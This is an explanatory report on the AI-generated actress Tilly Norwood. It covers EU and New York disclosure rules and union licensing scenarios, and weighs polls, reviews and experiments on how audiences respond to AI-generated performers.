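Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which covers far more than advertising, requires companies that provide image, video or sound generators to mark the output in a form that software can detect. Companies that use a generator to make a "deep fake" have to tell the audience that the content is artificial. Google would be responsible for the invisible mark in a Veo clip, and Particle6 for any visible label.

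It is unclear whether a picture of Norwood is a deep fake under the Act, which defines one as generated or manipulated content that "resembles existing persons, objects, places, entities or events" and would falsely appear authentic. An invented woman does not resemble an existing person in the intended sense, which suggests that the picture needs no label. But a realistic shot of her outside a real cinema in Paris might qualify because the cinema is an existing place. New York's definition avoids this problem because it was written for invented performers.

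The duty is lighter for evidently artistic, satirical or fictional works. The maker has to disclose that the work contains generated content, in a way that does not spoil it. For a feature film, a notice in the opening titles would probably be enough, without a label on every shot.

The duty to label deep fakes began on 2 August 2026, as did the marking duty for new generators. The European Commission had proposed giving generators already on the market until February 2027 to comply with the marking duty, but negotiators for the Parliament and the member states agreed in May 2026 to shorten that extension to 2 December 2026. Breaching either duty can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small companies, the limit is the lower of the two.

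The EU's AI Act applies to companies outside the EU when people inside it use the output. Providers of AI systems that talk to the public must make sure users know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. "Talking Tilly" should easily meet that rule, since Particle6 markets the character as an AI actress.

### One character, three producers

Suppose three companies want to license Tilly Norwood from Particle6. A US studio wants the character to play a barista in a romantic comedy, a British independent company wants it to play the lead in a thriller, and a US shampoo company wants it to appear in a commercial.

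The US studio has signed the 2026 contract, so it should first decide who will perform the part. If it hires an actor for performance capture, it employs that actor on union terms and the character is not a Synthetic. If software supplies both the voice and the performance, the studio must notify SAG-AFTRA and bargain. It would also have to show what Norwood adds that neither an actress nor her digital replica could, which would be very hard for a barista role. Its practical choices are to cast a human, reach a deal with the union, or go ahead and risk damages.

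The studio would have a much better argument if the barista were an android rather than an ordinary human. It could say that the role is not a human one, so the test would not apply. Crabtree-Ireland's example suggests that the union would instead apply the test and treat the fact that the character is an android as a possible reason for passing it.

The independent British company need not notify SAG-AFTRA or show any additional value unless it has signed a contract with the union. Hiring a SAG-AFTRA member for another role would change that because of Global Rule One. The company's agreement with Equity governs how it treats the human cast. British law imposes no general duty to label a generated performer, but if the film is shown in the EU, the company should consider a notice in the titles. A trailer in New York would fall under the exception for films in the state's disclosure law.

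The shampoo company has to check whether it, or the agency making the commercial, is bound by the union's advertising contract. The memorandum of agreement that SAG-AFTRA (2025) signed with the industry runs until 31 March 2028 and covers advertisers and agencies that authorised the Joint Policy Committee to bargain for them or that signed separately. If the company is bound and a human actor plays a principal role beside Norwood, it owes the one and a half session fees and the contributions within 30 days of the first broadcast. If the company is bound and Norwood appears alone, it has to negotiate over a contribution. A company outside the contract doesn't have to make these payments or negotiate.

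New York's law applies to the shampoo company whether or not it has signed anything with the union. The company could comply by printing "This performer was generated by AI" legibly on the screen while Norwood appears. Naming the character instead would be riskier, because many viewers have never heard the name Tilly Norwood and would assume it belonged to a real woman.

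## How audiences respond to AI-generated performers

A label disclosing that the woman in a shampoo advertisement is AI-generated will affect sales only if viewers care whether she is real. SAG-AFTRA said in September 2025 that audiences were not interested in computer-generated content, but Van der Velden had written that audiences cared about the story and not "whether the star has a pulse".

She has since softened that. "Humans still have a real affinity to watching other real humans," she told Marie Claire, and she thought this was the main reason not to make only AI films. Both sides therefore expect most people to prefer human actors, but they disagree about how much that preference will affect what people watch and buy.

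Much of the evidence is easy to misread because attention, liking, willingness to watch and willingness to pay are different things. Someone might share the clip of Norwood breaking into Cantonese without liking it. A viewer might watch a film starring the character on a streaming service they already pay for, but never buy a cinema ticket for it.

### Followers and views

The character's Instagram account had just over 1,400 followers on the day of the Zurich panel, about 50,000 by 3 October 2025, and nearly 100,000 by April 2026, according to Marie Claire for the April figure. It gained about 8,000 followers a day in the first week, when the news stories appeared, and roughly 250 a day over the next six months, as coverage declined.

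There is also an unsourced claim that "AI Commissioner" had more than 700,000 YouTube views by 2 October 2025. Even if that is right, the figure counts how many times people started a two-minute video that the press was calling the end of acting.

Controversy inflates such figures because each angry article leads readers to look out of curiosity. Social media services also tend to show people posts that attract many comments, including hostile ones. The Irish Times compared Norwood with Zsa Zsa Gabor, who became famous without making many well-known films, and admitted that its own article was adding to the publicity.

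Anthony Palomba, a business professor at the University of Virginia, doubted that attention to Norwood would last. He told Duff in *AI ‘Actor’ Tilly Norwood Isn’t Real* that people are often more interested in their own reactions to AI personas than in the personas. He wondered whether Norwood was closer to an advertising mascot, such as the green M&M, than to Taylor Swift.

A virtual character can still build a lasting following. The virtual influencer Lil Miquela has 2.3 million Instagram followers, according to TheWrap, more than 20 times as many as Norwood had in April. But Miquela's makers spent years posting pictures and stories for those followers, most of whom did not come in one week of outrage.

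### What reviewers disliked

Critics who wrote about "AI Commissioner" after the panel were harsh. Stuart Heritage of The Guardian found the sketch technically competent but "relentlessly unfunny to watch", with sloppy writing and wooden delivery. He also noticed that Norwood's teeth kept blurring into a single white block. Joshua Wolens of PC Gamer wrote that the mouth moved so much that the skeleton seemed about to leave the body. William Hughes of The A.V. Club complained of the uncanny valley, the unease people feel at a figure that looks almost human.

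These faults have different causes. The unfunny script is the fault of Van der Velden's and ChatGPT's writing, since a human actress would have had to deliver the same jokes. The problems with the teeth and mouth come from the video software of mid-2025, which has since improved. Wooden delivery is the more serious criticism of a generated performer, because a lead who never sounds as if she means her lines would ruin a film, while odd teeth in a few shots would not.

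Reviewers of "Take the Lead" objected mainly to its message. The lyrics described AI as "the key" and not the enemy, and Particle6 released the song a few days before the Oscars. Popverse's *AI "actress" Tilly Norwood releases music video shaming actors for hating AI* called it tone deaf. According to Marie Claire, the online response showed little appetite for the future the song promoted. A human pop star singing the same words that week would probably have annoyed actors too.

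Marie Claire reports that an AI-animated series of short films also met a strong backlash in January 2026, even though it came from a respected director, Darren Aronofsky, who made *Black Swan*. The Hollywood Reporter judged that "high-end AI slop is still AI slop", using the usual insult for cheap, mass-produced AI content.

The reviews are good evidence that early AI-generated performances had obvious faults. They are weaker evidence of how audiences would respond to a better performance, because every reviewer knew that AI had made the work and most had just read a week of angry coverage. People who comment online also usually have strong feelings.

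### What people tell pollsters

Between 2 and 5 October 2025, just after SAG-AFTRA's statement, YouGov asked 1,106 American adult citizens how an AI-generated character in a live-action film would affect their interest in watching it. YouGov's *AI and Filmmaking* (2025) reports that 53% said they would be less interested and 6% said they would be more interested. Another 26% said their interest would not change, and 15% were not sure.

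A few days later, YouGov (2025) put a similar question to 5,382 adults in Great Britain. It asked whether they would be more or less likely to watch a live-action film if they knew an AI-generated actor was playing one of the characters instead of a human. In all, 60% said less likely, including 44% who said much less likely, and about 5% said more likely.

The British wording is clearer, because an "AI-generated character" could be a dragon or a robot. But the phrase "instead of a human" reminds people that an actor has lost a part, which may have led a few more of them to refuse.

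The American poll also asked which uses of AI in film-making were acceptable. The people missing from each row below were not sure.

| Use of AI | Acceptable | Unacceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Generating visual effects | 61% | 21% |
| Making an actor look younger | 38% | 40% |
| Writing the script | 25% | 57% |
| Playing a role that a human would normally play | 18% | 65% |
| Replacing all the actors | 11% | 75% |

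People are much more hostile to AI actors than to AI in films generally. In a separate British poll by YouGov, 48% said it was acceptable for film-makers to use AI, and 39% said it was not. In *How Much AI Will Audiences Accept in Music and Movies?*, Daniel Parris of the newsletter Stat Significant found the same pattern in several surveys. Many people with no opinion about AI in film took a side once the questions became specific. He thinks people are most protective of the work they understand and get attached to, such as acting, singing and writing.

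Palomba suggested that Generation Alpha, the children now growing up with AI, may be more open to AI characters. In the American poll, however, 76% of adults aged 18 to 29 thought it unacceptable for AI to play a human's role, compared with 56% of those aged 30 to 44. Each group had fewer than 300 people, so the exact gap is uncertain, but it is large enough to suggest that acceptance does not rise steadily as people get younger.

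YouGov (2026) polled 2,012 UK adults about advertising and found that 69% had seen online advertisements with AI-generated actors by July 2026. Of those, 76% disliked them and 68% found them less convincing than humans. Of the whole sample, 38% accepted AI-generated actors for entertainment or storytelling, and 44% accepted them as background characters.

This poll suggests that the hostility lasted beyond the first two weeks. Stein reported the announcement of *Misaligned* on the first day of the survey, but the questions were about advertisements and the news can't have reached many respondents. A bigger problem is that people can only dislike AI actors they recognize as AI, so their answers would not reflect any they had mistaken for real people in advertisements.

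The National Research Group, a film market research company, got a milder result in a survey for TheWrap. Its respondents were as negative as YouGov's about the quality of the acting: 56% thought AI actors would never be as good as humans, and 7% thought they already were. But when respondents were asked how AI would affect their interest in various kinds of entertainment, the largest group generally said it would make no difference. TheWrap does not give the sample size or the exact wording. The question about interest was apparently about using AI to create something, which a respondent could take to mean anything from visual effects to the entire cast.

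### Why people who say no might still watch

Someone who tells a pollster they dislike the idea of an AI actor may still watch a thriller that everyone at work is talking about, much as people who object to a company's behaviour often keep buying its products. Poll respondents give up nothing by objecting, and they have no particular film in mind. When they choose something to watch, they also consider the story, the human co-stars, friends' recommendations and what else is on that evening.

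A film can also succeed even if most people don't see it. If 5% of American adults, about 13 million people, each bought one ticket at the 2026 average price of $16.30, the film would take more than $200 million. In YouGov's American poll, 32% said that an AI-generated character would leave their interest unchanged or increase it. So SAG-AFTRA could be right about most people, and the remaining audience could still be large enough for a hit. Casting Norwood to attract audiences would still be risky, because nearly nine times as many people said an AI-generated character would reduce their interest as said it would increase it.

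Recent films offer some evidence that a modest use of AI doesn't have to keep audiences away. *The Brutalist* drew criticism for using AI to adjust its actors' Hungarian, but it won three Oscars and earned about $50 million worldwide on a budget of less than $10 million. Duke University points out that *Everything Everywhere All at Once* used Runway's software to cut figures out of their backgrounds and drew few complaints, perhaps because few people in 2022 knew that such tools existed. Both films are weak evidence of how audiences would respond to an AI-generated lead, because human actors played the main parts.

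*Late Night With the Devil*, a horror film set in the 1970s, used AI for a few graphics in its fictional talk show. Parris watched it without noticing them, then found furious reviews on the film site Letterboxd. One reviewer regretted paying to see it. Another, a graphic designer, refused to rate it higher because of the AI, whether or not the film was enjoyable. These reviewers had already watched the film, so their objection affected its reputation more than their own attendance, though poor ratings can still deter later viewers.

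Viewers may also overestimate their ability to spot a generated performer. In the American poll, 41% of respondents believed they could tell, including 61% of those under 30. In *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026), human reviewers labelled thousands of real and generated clips as real, generated or uncertain. They correctly identified 68.6% of the clips from freely downloadable video generators, but only 52.9% of those from commercial services such as the ones Particle6 uses. A cinema audience following a story would probably miss more, because the reviewers knew some clips were fake and were looking for them. However, two hours of a lead actor's face in close-up would give viewers far more chances to notice a mistake than a short clip does.

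The best evidence that large audiences will watch generated performers comes from China, where the AI thriller *The Inverse Zone* drew millions of likes. The large number of AI microdramas released there is weaker evidence because it reflects what producers make rather than what people choose to watch.

### Experiments with and without a label

Poll respondents predict their own reactions, but researchers can measure actual reactions by showing two groups the same work and telling only one that AI made it. If the informed group likes it less, the cause must be the information rather than flaws in the work, such as blurred teeth or a bad joke.

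*What's Behind the Magic?* (Bruen and Jeon, 2025) studied how audiences responded to live dance with and without AI-assisted visuals. A professional dancer performed the same 12-minute choreography four times in front of a large screen. Sensors followed the dancer's breathing and position, which changed the petals, waves and stars on the screen. A technologist designed the images and how they responded for two of the performances, and AI tools, mainly ChatGPT, supplied or supported that work for the other two. For each version, one audience heard how the technology worked before the show, and the other heard only after filling in a survey.

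Among the people who saw the AI version, the nine who were told about the AI afterwards rated the visuals higher for artistic merit than the 12 who were told beforehand. Those told beforehand were more likely to find the visuals random.

That result would make sense if knowing about AI makes people judge less generously, but the study is too small to show this reliably. It had 39 participants, and each group saw a different performance, so a technical problem or a better performance on one night could have produced the difference. Bruen and Jeon acknowledge some technical problems. They also made more than 100 statistical comparisons, about six of which would normally look significant by chance. The performer was human every time, and the AI worked on the scenery and sound, so the result applies more directly to AI-designed staging than to an AI-generated actor.

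Larger studies of pictures and music support the main finding. *Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) reviews experiments in which people rated the same paintings as less beautiful, profound and valuable when they were labeled as AI-made. AI labels also made music less appealing.

Their own study looked at what people assume when art has no label. In an online test, 11,123 people judged whether humans or AI had made each of 50 pictures. The typical participant got 60% right. Participants judged their favourite picture to be human-made 76.6% of the time, while others judged the same pictures human-made 54.6% of the time. Participants who were most negative about AI art still chose an AI-generated favourite 47% of the time, often believing that a human had made it.

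There are at least two explanations. People may enjoy a picture more because they think a person made it, or they may be moved by a picture and conclude that a person must have made it. The test can't distinguish between these, partly because participants named a favourite only after making all their judgments. They were also mostly readers of one blog, who may be unusually interested in AI. But the study shows that someone can sincerely dislike AI art and still love a piece of it. Many of the 60% in Britain who said they would be less likely to watch an AI-generated actor could presumably enjoy one in the same way, if they didn't know it was AI-generated.

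Unlike those studies, *Creative destruction* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) asked people to spend money, in three experiments with 1,025 Americans. Some participants improved a plain computer game, such as a version of Pong, by instructing an AI coding program. A language model also redesigned the same games on its own. Other participants tried the results and said how much they would pay to play an improved game for at least a minute instead of the plain one, under rules that gave them a reason to answer honestly.

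In the first experiment, people offered an average of 47 cents for games designed by AI alone and 37 cents for games designed by humans. Telling people who had designed a game made almost no difference. Across the experiments that tested this, people valued AI games 6.8 cents more than human ones when they did not know the designer and 6.0 cents more when they did, a gap that chance could easily produce.

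This is the strongest experimental support for Van der Velden's view that people care about the product and not its maker, but it doesn't transfer easily to acting. All the games relied on AI for their code, so nobody chose between a handmade game and an AI-generated one. Pong also has no performer, and few people play it to learn how its designer felt about life. Paying a few cents for a minute's play is also a much smaller commitment than an evening at the cinema.

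In *PaperTok* (2026), people watched short AI-generated videos about scientific research, then said whether knowing that AI had made the videos affected their opinion of them. Among the general audience, 55% said it made no difference and 36% said they trusted the videos less. Among the scientists who took part, 66.7% said they trusted them less. These figures are self-reported, and people often misjudge what influences their opinions. The findings also may not apply to AI-generated performers, because viewers don't need to believe in a character to follow an explanation of a research paper.

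None of these experiments tested an actor playing a part on screen. Particle6 could run a simple experiment that does, using "Take the Lead". It could show everyone the video and tell them that AI had generated the woman on screen, but tell only half of them that Van der Velden had performed the role. It could then offer everyone a choice between a small payment and another video. Any difference between the two groups' choices would come from knowing that a person had performed the role.

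### What The Velvet Sundown shows

Yves Bergquist, who works on AI and media at the University of Southern California, dismissed the idea of AI actors in September 2025, arguing partly that there were no successful AI musicians. Fiona Sturges of The Independent gave the Velvet Sundown as a counterexample. The rock band, whose four members were invented, got a million plays on Spotify that summer before listeners learned that AI had generated it.

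Those plays show that people will listen to generated music if they don't know what it is. They don't show how many listeners liked it, or even chose it, because Spotify plays include songs that come up in a playlist in the background. The plays are also a reason to be cautious about polls, since respondents to the National Research Group's survey were more likely to be put off by AI in music albums and podcasts than in other kinds of entertainment.

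Some AI-generated music has kept an audience after its origin became public. Songs by the AI singer Xania Monet reached an American radio chart in the autumn of 2025, after weeks of publicity about the artificial voice. In January 2026 Sweden's official chart excluded a largely AI-generated song that had enough streams to qualify. But these are exceptions. Woodbridge and O'Hare (2026), who use AI in their own creative work, report in their book *Dream Machine* that fully AI-generated tracks get 1% to 3% of streams on the music service Deezer. By October 2026 such tracks made up more than half of Deezer's new uploads on peak days. This gap is weaker evidence against the appeal of AI music than it looks, because most new songs by humans also get very few plays and compete with decades of older music.

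Film acting is a harder test than any of this. A song lasts about three minutes, costs a subscriber nothing extra and can play in the background, whereas a film requires two hours of attention and often a ticket. Listeners also rarely need to see the singer. The Velvet Sundown needed only a few still pictures of its band, while an AI-generated lead actor has to look and move like the same person in every scene. Many people also go to films to see particular actors, whom they feel they know from earlier roles and interviews.

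The biggest difference is that The Velvet Sundown's use of AI was a secret, while Norwood is famous for being artificial. A studio would struggle to hide that a lead was AI-generated, since journalists would want to interview her and soon find that she had no past. In a November 2025 interview with Variety, Van der Velden doubted that people watching a fully AI-made film would "know the difference". She may be right about how the images will look, but everyone who buys a ticket to see Norwood will already know that she is AI-generated.

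Background performers are much closer to the music case. Nobody asks to interview an extra, and viewers could watch hundreds of AI-generated ones without finding out. Parris expects AI to enter films through background roles before moving into larger ones, and thinks a hundred unnoticed AI extras are a greater danger than one AI performer in close-up.
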